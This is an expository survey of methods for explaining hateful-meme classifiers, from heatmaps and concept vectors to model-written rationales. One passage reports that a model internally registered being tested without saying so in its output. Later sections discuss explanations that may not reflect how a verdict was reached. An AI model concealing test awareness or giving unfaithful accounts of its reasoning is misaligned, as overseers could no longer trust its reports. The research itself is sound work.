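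Research on memes has focused on written explanations. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) asked people to rate written interpretations of 150 hateful memes, and *ExPO-HM* (2025) asked raters how helpful a model's written reasons were. SEMANTIFY's raters scored words chosen by Integrated Gradients, but only for how well the words suited the meme.

No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell from a heatmap which implied meaning a meme classifier relied on. Applying the results for foxes and taxis to memes is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because knowing which part of an image mattered seldom reveals which implied meaning the classifier relied on, as the earlier example of the two frog networks showed. The fox participants had the evidence in front of them, even if they could not pick it out, whereas the frog's political history is not in the picture.

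An experienced moderator, however, may know more about memes than the participants in the fox experiment knew about foxes. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how a reader first notices the most prominent region of a heatmap and then interprets it using knowledge of the model, the data and the explanation method. A moderator who knows the frog's history could supply the meaning missing from the heatmap and might often be right. But she could also credit the classifier with knowledge it does not have. Müller found too few studies of expertise to show which is more likely.

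Colin and colleagues' method could directly test whether heatmaps convey a classifier's rule. Researchers could train one classifier to detect hate symbols and another to flag cartoons, then use new images to confirm that each had learned its intended rule. Participants would study heatmaps from one classifier, including several of Pepe the Frog, and then predict its answer for a harmless cartoon duck without seeing a heatmap. If they did no better than people who had seen only the classifier's answers, the heatmaps would have failed to convey the rule. Including both moderators and novices would show how much background knowledge helps.

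## Finding the concept inside the network

A network that has learned the frog's political history may represent it somewhere between input and output, even though that history is not in the picture. Anyone with full access to the network can record its activations, the intermediate values it calculates for a particular input, and some of these track ideas rather than shapes.

### Neurons that respond to a subject in many forms

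In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP. They ran many images through the network and collected those that activated a neuron most strongly. They also used gradients to adjust an image's pixels to maximize the neuron's activation.

One neuron in CLIP responded to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. These images share almost no pixels, so the neuron cannot depend on a single shape. An association that CLIP learned from captions connects them.

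A neuron for Donald Trump gives clearer evidence of outside knowledge. The researchers found one in every CLIP model they examined. It responded strongly to photographs and caricatures of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The hats have readable words on them, but nothing in Pence's face depicts Trump, so that link must come from the training data.

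Some of the associations are the kind of stereotypes that hateful memes rely on. OpenAI's announcement of the study describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America.

A neuron's response alone does not show that the neuron affects the label. One neuron in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the researchers used such text to activate it and make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The text may have changed other neurons too, but this is still stronger evidence that the neuron affects the label than a list of images that activate it.

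Most ideas do not have their own neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* notes that the vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises correspond to a combination of neurons. The researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. Yet they found no "San Francisco" neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". A developer who finds no neuron for Pepe the Frog therefore can't conclude that CLIP does not associate him with politics.

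### Concept activation vectors

If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations for one image are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Even when a concept involves many neurons, images that share it may lie further along a single direction in that space. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method developed by Kim and colleagues, looks for such a direction.

The user collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and has length 1. In some experiments, 30 examples of a concept were enough to find its vector.

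The next step measures whether moving along v would raise the score for a class. Let a(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class score:

S(x) = lim [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v, as ε → 0

The directional derivative S(x) measures how the class score changes as an image becomes slightly more "striped", just as an ordinary gradient measures how it changes as a pixel becomes slightly brighter. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive, so a score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means slightly more stripes would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra photographs.

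The method can distinguish the two frog networks that had identical heatmaps. Suppose one layer contains a value for "cartoon" and a value for "hate symbol". The network that detects hate symbols calculates −0.2 times the first plus 0.9 times the second, while the other calculates 0.7 times the first and does not use the second. With v = (0, 1) for "hate symbol", S(x) is 0.9 in the first network and 0 in the other.

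A concept vector comes from a limited set of examples, and even a random set of pictures produces one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless concept, and tighten the significance threshold to correct for testing multiple hypotheses.

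The test guards against chance quirks in the random photographs, but not against a fault in the concept examples. If the hate-symbol examples contain more cartoons than the random photographs do, v may tilt slightly towards "cartoon" in every run, for example to about (0.05, 1). In the network that ignores hate symbols, S(x) is then 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for every image. Because this value is positive, however small, the TCAV score is 1, the same as in the network that relies on hate symbols. Kim and colleagues point out that a user could measure the size of S(x) instead of only its sign, which would show the difference between these two networks.

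With 500 runs, the t-test can also detect small departures from 0.5. The standard error is at most about 0.022, so an average of 0.56 would be significant. A significant result therefore shows a consistent relation, but not necessarily an important one.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two standard image classifiers, and many results matched common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. In their experiment with captions written into photographs, TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the caption.

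Their test of the concept "CEO" is the most relevant to memes, because a photograph of a chief executive shows a person in a suit but not the person's position. They sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the "CEO" vector, and the top three showed pinstripes. The vector evidently represented business clothes. A vector trained on racist memes could likewise represent the skin colour of the people shown or the lettering.

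Better comparison examples would help. Kim and colleagues also train vectors to separate two related concepts, such as "striped" and "dotted", rather than one concept from random pictures. A developer could do the same with hateful memes and their benign confounders. She would need to add the missing fourth pairing of picture and caption, so that adding up separate signals from each would not be enough to tell the two groups apart.

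### A heatmap for each concept

TCAV summarises a whole class of images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for explaining individual predictions. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back to the pixels and assigns a share to each channel of a hidden layer along the way. A channel is one filter's feature map, and it may respond to something recognisable, such as fur.

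Concept relevance propagation keeps the share of one chosen channel and sets the shares of the others in that layer to zero before continuing to the pixels. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone. The backward pass simply divides up whatever it receives, so the separate maps add up to the ordinary one:

R(x) = Σₖ R(x | channel k)

This separates the terms that an ordinary heatmap adds together. A network that detects hate symbols would give one map with −0.2 over the frog for "cartoon" and another with +0.9 over the frog for "hate symbol".

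Both maps cover the same frog, so the reader still needs to know what each channel responds to. To show this, Achtibat and colleagues select other images in which the channel contributed most to the output, and display only the parts that mattered. They don't use the images that activate the channel most, which would be the usual choice, because they found that high activation does not always mean the network used the channel for its prediction.

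In one test, a network identified a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, in a photograph. The ordinary map highlighted the bird's head, including a black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. The separate channel maps placed "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and two "dots" channels on the body. Adding up the scores in each map showed that the dotted texture contributed most, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. The network had also used a red stripe in the tail.

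Researchers choose the names by interpreting the example images. They could name an implied meaning in the same way if the examples were varied enough. If a channel's examples were swastikas, burning crosses and Pepe the Frog, a reader who knew these symbols would probably think of hate, even though they share no shape. But if the examples were all cartoon animals, she would suspect that the network had only recognised a cartoon.

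The method can also trace a channel's share back to channels in earlier layers. Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they named "animal on branch" and found that it depended on earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. For the frog, this could help show whether a "hate symbol" channel depended on the whole character or only on the shape of his eyes.

They report advantages over several ordinary heatmaps in a study with human participants. However, their examples involve visible features, and a meme classifier may not have one channel for each meaning. If the meaning "nobody loves you" depended on 50 channels, the method would return 50 maps of a tumbleweed and a caption, and the reader would have to interpret a separate set of examples for each map.

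### Sparse autoencoders

Another difficulty is that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an older image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to believe that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping the concepts, and began training sparse autoencoders to separate them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which only a few values may differ from zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

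z = ReLU(top k values of W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, D, b and c contain trained weights. Because only k values can be active at once, training tends to make each one capture something distinct, such as "bus". Researchers call these values latents.

Normally, each network needs its own autoencoder, and the latents of one do not match those of another. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a single set of 8,192 latents for CLIP's image network, CLIP's text network and DINO, which processes only images. Their method adds up the three networks' values for each latent, picks the k latents with the highest totals and uses them for all three networks. It also trains each network's latents to rebuild the activations of the other two.

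SPARC scored 0.80 on a measure of how well the latents' concepts matched across networks, where 1 is perfect overlap, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method. About 84% of SPARC's latents were active in all three networks, compared with 45% for the earlier method. None of SPARC's latents were active in only one or two networks. Individual latents for buses, cats and balloons produced sensible heatmaps in both image networks and sensible word scores in captions.

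Some of this agreement is built in, because the shared selection makes the networks use the same latents. That would be a problem with memes. Suppose a latent for "hate" gets 0.1 from the picture and 5 from the caption. The total may put it in the top k, and the autoencoder will then record it as active for the picture, although the picture alone would not have activated it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also assume that the picture and the text represent the same thing. A photograph of a bus captioned "a bus" fits this assumption, but a meme that pairs "look how many people love you" with a picture of a tumbleweed does not.

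In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that networks need this kind of separation, arguing that most neurons already have one main job. He helped write the 2021 study of CLIP and offers this as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

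Cammarata thinks that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things mainly because they pick up associated features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron for a cartoon frog might also come to respond to political text in this way. His hypothesis would not solve the San Francisco problem, because representing a concept can still take several neurons even if each neuron has one clear role.

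His essay also shows how a neuron's label can be wrong. An automatic tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* also responded to unrelated things. Often the neuron was responding because "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding words.

### Concepts from a prepared list

Sparse autoencoders and most methods that search for concepts return numbered patterns, which someone then has to name. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) choose the names first instead. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, leaves the classifier unchanged.

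For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The method then draws a small red circle at each position in an image and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches each concept. These similarities form a table S with one row per position and one column per concept. A second table, A, holds the classifier's activations at the same positions. The method searches for a table W with no negative numbers that makes this error as small as possible:

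½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖²

Each column of W describes how one named concept appears in the classifier's activations. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds how much of each concept is needed to best reproduce the activations at each position.

Akash and colleagues compared it with FACE, CRAFT and ICE, three methods that find unnamed concepts. Insertion measures how well a few top concepts restore the prediction, and deletion measures how much removing them damages it. Higher scores are better for both. The results below are for 500 categories of everyday photographs.

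| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Names the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | Yes |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | No |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | No |

Named concepts therefore did about as well as the best unnamed ones. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn S instead of fixing it from the names, the rebuilt activations still gave the right labels, but the deletion score fell sharply. This suggests that using the names led the method towards patterns the classifier uses.

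The same result means that rebuilding the activations well is poor evidence that the list contains the right concepts. The fixed list reproduced practically every prediction, but so did unnamed patterns. If a meme classifier relied on a stereotype that the language model had not proposed, the method could spread the relevant activations over the concepts it did have, such as "man" and "traditional dress". The researchers instruct the language model to propose visual attributes such as parts, textures and poses, and they filter out any concept that overlaps with the class name. The filter prevents leakage, but for a class called "racist" it would probably remove "racism".

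The percentages in each explanation are also easy to misread, because they measure a concept's share of the rebuilt activations, not its effect on the label. Suppose "cartoon" contributes 9 units to a channel that the final stage doesn't use, and "hate symbol" contributes 1 unit to a channel that determines the label. The explanation would show 90% for "cartoon" and 10% for "hate symbol".

### Concepts that must have a location

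Tokas and colleagues measure the effect on the output directly. Their method, Hide and Seek, needs no access to the classifier's activations. For a concept such as "smiling", a separate vision-language model finds the 50 images that match it best and the closest-matching patches in each, which make up about 7% of the image. The method covers these patches and records how far the classifier's output falls. It tries several kinds of covering, including blurring and plain colours, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to the vision-language model.

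To test the method, Tokas and colleagues covered the regions that people or a segmentation program had outlined for each concept, and treated the change in the classifier's output as the correct measure of the concept's importance. For three classifiers, they compared the resulting ranking of concepts with each method's ranking, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. On photographs of faces, Hide and Seek scored between 0.42 and 0.62, and TCAV between 0.19 and 0.32. On everyday scenes, Hide and Seek scored between 0.26 and 0.34, and TCAV between 0.03 and 0.12.

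The comparison favours Hide and Seek because the correct answers were also found by covering parts of images. TCAV measures the effect of a small step inside the network, which can differ from the effect of hiding a region even when both measurements are right. Tokas and colleagues ran a further experiment to address this concern. The low scores on everyday scenes also give reason for caution about Hide and Seek itself.

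The method did find plausible biases in ten programs that caption photographs. In nine of them, a tie ranked among the objects that most favoured words for men, and in seven, a cake ranked among those that most favoured words for women.

Tokas and colleagues say that the method cannot score abstract concepts such as happiness, because nobody can mask them. The method can mask a smile, but a smile is only one sign of happiness. For the frog meme, it could score "frog" or "cartoon animal" but not "alt-right symbol".

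*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, even though it uses activations. It takes a list of attributes for each class, uses a segmentation program to look for each one in photographs, and keeps those found often enough. An attribute that has no outline, such as "racism", should fail at this step. Building vectors from outlined regions helps keep the background out of a concept such as "yellow beak", but the method has nothing to build from when a concept has no region.

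### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe activations without a fixed list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information.

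The descriptions became more informative during training in three versions of Anthropic's Claude. For example, they could mention a user's occupation that the context only implied. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases where the model had internally represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

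In principle, such a tool could produce "alt-right symbol" for the frog even if nobody had thought of that concept. But training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The two copies could develop a shared code, much as the digit-classifying network encoded its answer in the position of a single pixel. A description could also combine a true detail that helps with the rebuilding and a false one that does not make it less accurate.

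Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write examples instead of descriptions. Given a direction in another model's activations, the trained model writes text that should activate that direction strongly. A user can check the text by running it through the other model, which is a more direct test than a description allows. The examples activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder latents that Feng had kept out of training. They also matched new activations more closely than examples found by searching a collection of existing text.

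A developer who got back several texts about far-right frogs would know that those texts activate the direction, but not what else activates it or whether the classifier uses it to choose a label.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts. It now focuses more on research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey worries that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

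Fraser-Taliente et al. and Feng worked with language model activations. Many vision-language models pass image patches through a language model, so the same approach should be possible for memes. But success with ordinary text does not show that it would find the meaning of an image.

### Checking that a classifier uses the concept

A concept that a researcher can detect inside the network may have no effect on the label. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a₂ is high only when a meme contains a hate symbol. If the classifier's output is simply a₁, a program that reads a₂ will detect hate symbols perfectly, even though they don't affect the label. This could easily happen in a meme classifier built on CLIP, which stores many associations that have nothing to do with the task. There was a similar fault in the bottleneck model that recognised birds' attributes almost perfectly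 but based much of its decision on others.

Elisha and colleagues propose a separate measurement for each question. The first is the average cosine between a concept's vector and the activations of image regions that contain the concept, which tests whether the vector fits its name. The second is the cosine between the vector and the gradient of the class score, which tests whether a step along the vector would raise the score. In the example, the direction (0, 1) could score high on the first measurement but would score 0 on the second, because the gradient is (1, 0).

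A gradient describes only small steps, and saturation can make it misleading. The developer can instead remove the concept and run the rest of the network again. With a concept vector v of length 1, the edited activations are:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

If removing the concept's direction lowers the frog meme's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the classifier used something in that direction. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has a similar effect. If the score does not fall, the concept may still matter, because other activations can contain a copy of it.

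She also needs to check that the direction's name matches what it detects. A direction called "hate symbol" should respond to swastikas as well as to the frog, but not to an ordinary cartoon frog. If it responds to both frogs, removing it may change the label for a reason unrelated to politics. New images provide the best evidence because those in the original set may share the same accidental correlation.

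No such check can show that a list of concepts is complete. The 18 concepts given to VisualBERT did not cover every stereotype a meme might use, so a researcher who tests only those 18 could find a real effect for "violence" but miss the more specific idea behind it. Leaving the list open, as the text-based tools do, reduces this risk but makes the answers harder to verify.

### Tracing an association to training examples

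Another way to explain the frog's political meaning is to find out where the network learned it. If it learned the meaning from web pages that show the frog beside far-right text, a reader can see the association in those pages, even if she cannot find it among the network's activations.

The simplest calculation follows a single training step. When a network with weights w trains on an example z, it changes its weights by −η∇L(z), where L is the error and η is the step size. The change in its output F for a meme x is then approximately:

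ΔF(x) ≈ −η ∇F(x) · ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. A positive result means that training on z raised the meme's score for "hateful". The sum of these changes over every step at which the network trained on z estimates z's total contribution to the score.

Another approach asks what would have happened without the example. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a statistical tool called influence functions to modern machine learning for this purpose. For a network trained on n examples, the estimated effect of removing z is:

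ΔF(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇F(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, accounts for how the weights would settle after the removal. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that the error curves upwards around it. Both conditions often fail in large networks, so the estimate can be poor.

Even an exact measure of one training example's influence can mislead. If 10,000 web pages link the frog to the far right, removing any one of them will barely change the network, so each page will appear unimportant. The same problem arises when a tester hides one of two insulting words in a caption. A better test would remove all the related examples together and retrain the network. A developer could do this with the few thousand memes used to train a classifier, but retraining CLIP on hundreds of millions of images would be very expensive.

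The memes alone may not explain how the classifier learned the frog's meaning, since a classifier built on CLIP can inherit that meaning from web pages CLIP had already trained on. Tracing the influence of those pages requires CLIP's training data, which OpenAI did not publish with the model. CLIP also trains on large batches of image-text pairs, so the effect of one page depends partly on which others were in the same batch.

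Where the training data are available, the examples can support or weaken a proposed concept. If the most influential examples for a frog meme show several different far-right symbols, that is consistent with the network having learned a general idea of such symbols. If they are all near-copies of the same frog, the network may only have learned to flag that drawing. Retraining without the near-copies and testing the frog again would help show which of these it learned.

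## Explanations that a model writes in words

A vision-language model can write "the frog is a far-right symbol, so the greeting is a threat" about a meme that contains only a cartoon frog and the words "Welcome to our neighborhood". A heatmap can only score parts of the input, but a written explanation can use any word the model knows and describe relations between things, such as who is insulting whom. SEMANTIFY's keywords could include "racism" but not that kind of relation.

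An attribution method at least calculates its scores from the classifier itself, but a written explanation is more output from the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the label. Suppose a model flags a harmless caption because it contains the word "Islamic". If its training text included explanations of why certain memes insult Muslims, the model could write a convincing one for this caption without mentioning that a single word triggered the label.

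### Reasons written by people

To judge a model's explanations, researchers need good ones for comparison. Hee and colleagues collected explanations of why memes are hateful in a dataset called HatReD, which *ExPO-HM* described in 2025 as the only open dataset of its kind. It has 3,304 explanations, slightly more than one per meme, because some memes attack more than one group. The annotators already knew that each meme was hateful, what kind of group it attacked and how. They used a template that names the group and the insult. On a sample of 1,200 memes, they rated each other's explanations 4.81 out of 5 for relevance.

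These reasons explain the memes rather than how a classifier labels them. A model whose explanation matches an annotator's has probably interpreted the meme much as a person would, but it may have chosen its label for other reasons.

Hee and colleagues also trained several language models to write such reasons. The best, a text-only model called T5, scored 3.11 for relevance, compared with 4.35 for the human reasons in the same test. One of its mistakes involved a photograph of an older white man with a caption about the face of terrorism. Instead of the photograph, T5 received a machine-written description, "portrait of a senior man". It wrote a fluent explanation saying that the meme vilified Muslims. When the researchers added "white" to the description, T5 wrote that the meme vilified white people. Without that detail, it had apparently relied on a common stereotype.

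### IntMeme: classifying from an interpretation

*Demystifying Hateful Content* presents IntMeme, which uses a written interpretation as evidence for the label. A vision-language model first describes the picture. It then receives this description and the meme's text, and writes three sentences about the message and any prejudice in it. Nobody tells it the correct label. One network turns the interpretation into a list of numbers I, and another turns the meme itself into a list M. The last layer combines them:

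score = w_M · M + w_I · I + b

The better of two versions reached 71.5% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 70.3% for the same classifier without the interpretation. That gain is no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The interpretation more clearly improved how often the classifier scored a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, from 78.5% to 81.5%. Given only the interpretation, the classifier did this 77.3% of the time, so the interpretations contain much of the information it needs.

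These averages do not show whether the interpretation mattered for a particular meme. The researchers examined two memes with LIME, which scored the words of the interpretation. For a picture of a girl with a gun, captioned "white kids dreaming", high-scoring words included "dangerous" and "violence", which are not in the caption. LIME could score these words because the interpretation was part of the classifier's input, much as the 18 added concepts were for VisualBERT.

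The other meme showed a crowd with rainbow flags and a caption calling the people in the street mentally ill. The interpretation described this as a comment on people with mental disorders and missed the insult to gay and transgender people. IntMeme still labelled the meme hateful, and LIME gave high scores to "mentally" and "ill". The interpretation therefore seems to have influenced the label even though it was wrong about the meme. Reading it would help a moderator understand the classifier's decision but mislead them about what the post meant.

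Three students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 5 for both accuracy and helpfulness. To check that the students were paying attention, the researchers included 15 interpretations that belonged to other memes. Giving the classifier the same mismatched interpretations would have been a useful test. Because the score is the sum of two parts, the change in w_I · I would equal the swap's effect on the score.

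### ExPO-HM: explaining before deciding

IntMeme uses one model to write an explanation and another to give the verdict. *ExPO-HM* trains a single model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, to do both, with the explanation first. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the explanation can influence the verdict.

The training starts with a policy manual that defines protected groups and kinds of attack, such as mocking and exclusion. The model learns to name the attacks and groups that apply to each meme. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes several explanations and answers for the same meme, and training strengthens those that earn more reward than the others. For the first half of this stage, the questions ask only about the kind of attack and the target. After that, half of the questions ask whether the meme is hateful.

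In the table, F1 measures detection on Hateful Memes. The last column shows GPT-4o mini's rating of how well the explanations matched HatReD's.

| Training | Output | F1 | Match with human reasons (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Verdict | 75.0 | – |
| Labels only | Explanation, then verdict | 74.5 | 5.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Explanation, then verdict | 74.5 | 5.2 |
| ExPO-HM | Explanation, then verdict | 81.1 | 6.2 |

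Before ExPO-HM, models had not benefited from writing an explanation before giving a verdict. But the paper does not report how the fully trained model performs when it gives its verdict without an explanation, so some or all of ExPO-HM's gain could come from the policy manual and the more detailed labels.

How well the explanations match human reasons also depends partly on whether the model detects the hate. HatReD contains only hateful memes, so a model that wrongly classifies one as harmless will write an explanation that does not match. Human raters gave ExPO-HM's explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for standard reinforcement learning. A 2 meant that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

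The raters also judged whether each verdict followed logically from its explanation, and for ExPO-HM it always did. But the two would also be consistent if the model had produced the verdict first and then generated an explanation to fit it.

ExPO-HM gave poor reasons for some correct verdicts. One hateful meme shows a person covered in soap suds, with a caption about a dishwasher. The model's explanation was that "dishwasher" reduces a person to a machine, with no mention of women, the targets of this insult in the dataset. Its explanation for a picture of dogs captioned "a group of men" included prejudice against animals as a reason.

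### Confidence as a measure of reasoning

ExPO-HM's reward has a further part, which depends on how certain the model is of its verdict d after reading the meme x and writing the explanation e. The measure is conditional decision entropy:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log₂ p(d | e, x)

The sum is over the possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Training rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, on the theory that good reasoning leads to a clear and correct decision.

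Across the experiments, lower entropy went with a better match to human reasons, with a correlation of −0.78. However, this correlation is across models and training methods rather than individual memes, and better training could easily make a model both more confident and better at explaining.

Low entropy also does not show that the explanation affected the verdict, because the model can still see the meme. Suppose it writes 16 explanations for each of two memes, the number the researchers used to estimate entropy. For the first meme, eight explanations lead to a certain "yes" and eight to a certain "no". For the second, all 16 lead to a certain "yes". The entropy is 0 in both cases. A more informative measure would subtract it from the uncertainty about the verdict when nobody knows which explanation the model will write:

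H(d | x) − H(d | e, x)

This value is 1 for the first meme, where the verdict depends entirely on the explanation. It is 0 for the second, which could mean either that the explanations are irrelevant to the verdict or that all 16 give the same decisive reason. Telling these apart requires changing the explanation and checking whether the verdict changes.

### ProKDA: learning the background first

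Xu and colleagues argue that training a model to explain and classify at the same time makes it worse at both. In their comparison, the same model was 3.6 percentage points less accurate when it learned to explain first than when it learned only labels. Their method, ProKDA, separates the tasks. The model first learns from the notes based on Wikipedia articles, then learns to answer "yes" or "no". In a third stage, the researchers train it to prefer the right answer to the wrong one, using only the training memes on which it is less than 60% confident. This stage raised accuracy by 1.6 points, to 83.5%.

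Three master's students rated the explanations against HatReD's reasons. On a five-point scale, average soundness rose from 2.1 for the untrained model to 3.5 after training on the notes and 3.7 after all three stages. Persuasiveness rose from 2.4 to 3.8 and then 4.1. The second increase is surprising because the later stages contain no explanations. Possibly, a model that correctly recognises more memes as hateful has more chances to explain the hatred.

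In the accuracy tests, the researchers ask the model only for a "Yes" or "No". They use a separate prompt to ask how the picture and text convey hate. The model had written no explanation in those tests, so an explanation cannot have influenced its verdicts. The verdict and the explanation may still draw on the same knowledge. Training on the notes improved detection overall, which suggests that this knowledge is useful, but the improvement doesn't show which piece of knowledge determined the verdict on a given meme.

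ProKDA scores about two points higher than ExPO-HM on F1, but ExPO-HM's explanations are easier to test because a developer can edit them before the model gives its verdict. To do the same with ProKDA, she would first have to change how the model answers, which might change its verdicts.

### Knowledge that is still missing

ExPO-HM and ProKDA both fail on the same meme, a person's photograph captioned "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet". The nonsensical caption mocks people with intellectual disabilities by implying that the person pictured is unintelligent. ExPO-HM's explanation treats it as a harmless joke about the letter P. Interpreting the meme correctly requires inferring why anyone would attribute this sentence to the person in the picture, and facts about potatoes would not help with that.

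Other failures have different causes. ExPO-HM missed a meme that used the September 11 attacks to argue against immigration, and described it as a neutral statement about the attacks and security. Outside information about how people use the attacks in arguments over immigration might have helped. ProKDA missed a meme in which two people with intellectual disabilities make "vegetable soup". "Vegetable" is an insult for disabled people, and ExPO-HM had recognised it in a meme with a wheelchair. Xu and colleagues think ProKDA failed to detect the disability in the picture, which would mean it lacked visual information rather than cultural knowledge.

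*MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a model relevant knowledge when it classifies a meme. The researchers turned labelled memes and written reasoning from the MemeMind dataset into 2,541 general rules. One rule describes jokes that make non-consensual sexual behaviour seem normal. For a new meme, the model first writes its own interpretation without help. It then extracts keywords, retrieves up to three rules for harmful memes and three for harmless ones, and weighs them against its interpretation before giving a verdict.

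The rules and procedure together raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on MemeMind from 73.2% to 87.0%. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, reached 77.9% without the rules. It was usually right when it flagged a meme as harmful, but it found only 57% of the harmful ones.

Missing knowledge is one possible reason. Another is that GPT-5.5 applies a narrower definition of harm than MemeMind's annotators, whose labels also cover vulgar and sexual jokes. The rules come from those labels, so they may teach a model the annotators' definition of harm as well as what memes mean. But some of the benefit carries over to other data. With the same rules, Qwen's accuracy on a separate collection of memes about LGBTQ+ issues rose from 64.7% to 77.5%.

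When Gu and colleagues gave the model retrieved rules but removed the step that weighs them, its accuracy on MemeMind fell to 64.6%, lower than with no rules at all.

Three people rated the explanations for 1,000 memes, and MemeLogos averaged 4.43 out of 5 for "faithfulness", compared with 3.73 for Qwen alone. Like the ratings of SEMANTIFY's keywords, this score measures plausibility. Because an explanation can cite a particular rule, a better test is possible. A developer could delete that rule and rerun the model, then do the same with a rule that the explanation dismissed. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the cited rule should usually affect the model's output more.

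### Convincing reasons for opposite verdicts

High ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness if people can write a good explanation for either verdict. In *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to explain each of 7,042 Chinese memes both as harmless and as harmful. One meme pairs a picture of cute toy dogs with the phrase "vegetable dog", internet slang for an unskilled person. An annotator could explain it as harmless by calling the phrase a self-deprecating pun, or as harmful by calling it an insult.

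For memes that the dataset labels harmful, reviewers gave explanations arguing that the meme was harmful an average of 4.8 out of 5 for soundness, and explanations arguing that it was harmless an average of 4.3. Annotators rewrote explanations with low scores, so these averages are higher than they would have been for first drafts. Even so, a capable writer can evidently defend the wrong verdict quite well, and a language model that chose its verdict for a bad reason might also write a sound-looking defense of it.

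Researchers can check a model's account of itself by asking it to predict its own behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their study of VisualBERT. They gave GPT-3.5 a meme's text and a description of its picture, and asked whether the meme was offensive and why. They then asked it to rewrite the text so that its answer would be the opposite. Finally, they asked about the rewritten meme in a new conversation, so that the earlier answers could not influence the model. With LLaVA-1.6-34B, a vision-language model, they put the new text back into the picture.

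They show two examples for each model, and the verdict does not flip in any of them. They conclude that explanations from such models are unfaithful and that people should not trust them to show how the models work.

Four examples cannot support such a broad conclusion. The researchers present them as failures and do not report how often the models passed. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

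A failure can also have several causes. The model may have misidentified what led it to classify the meme as offensive, or identified it correctly but written a poor replacement. Its verdicts may also vary between conversations, which the researchers could have checked by asking about the original meme several times.

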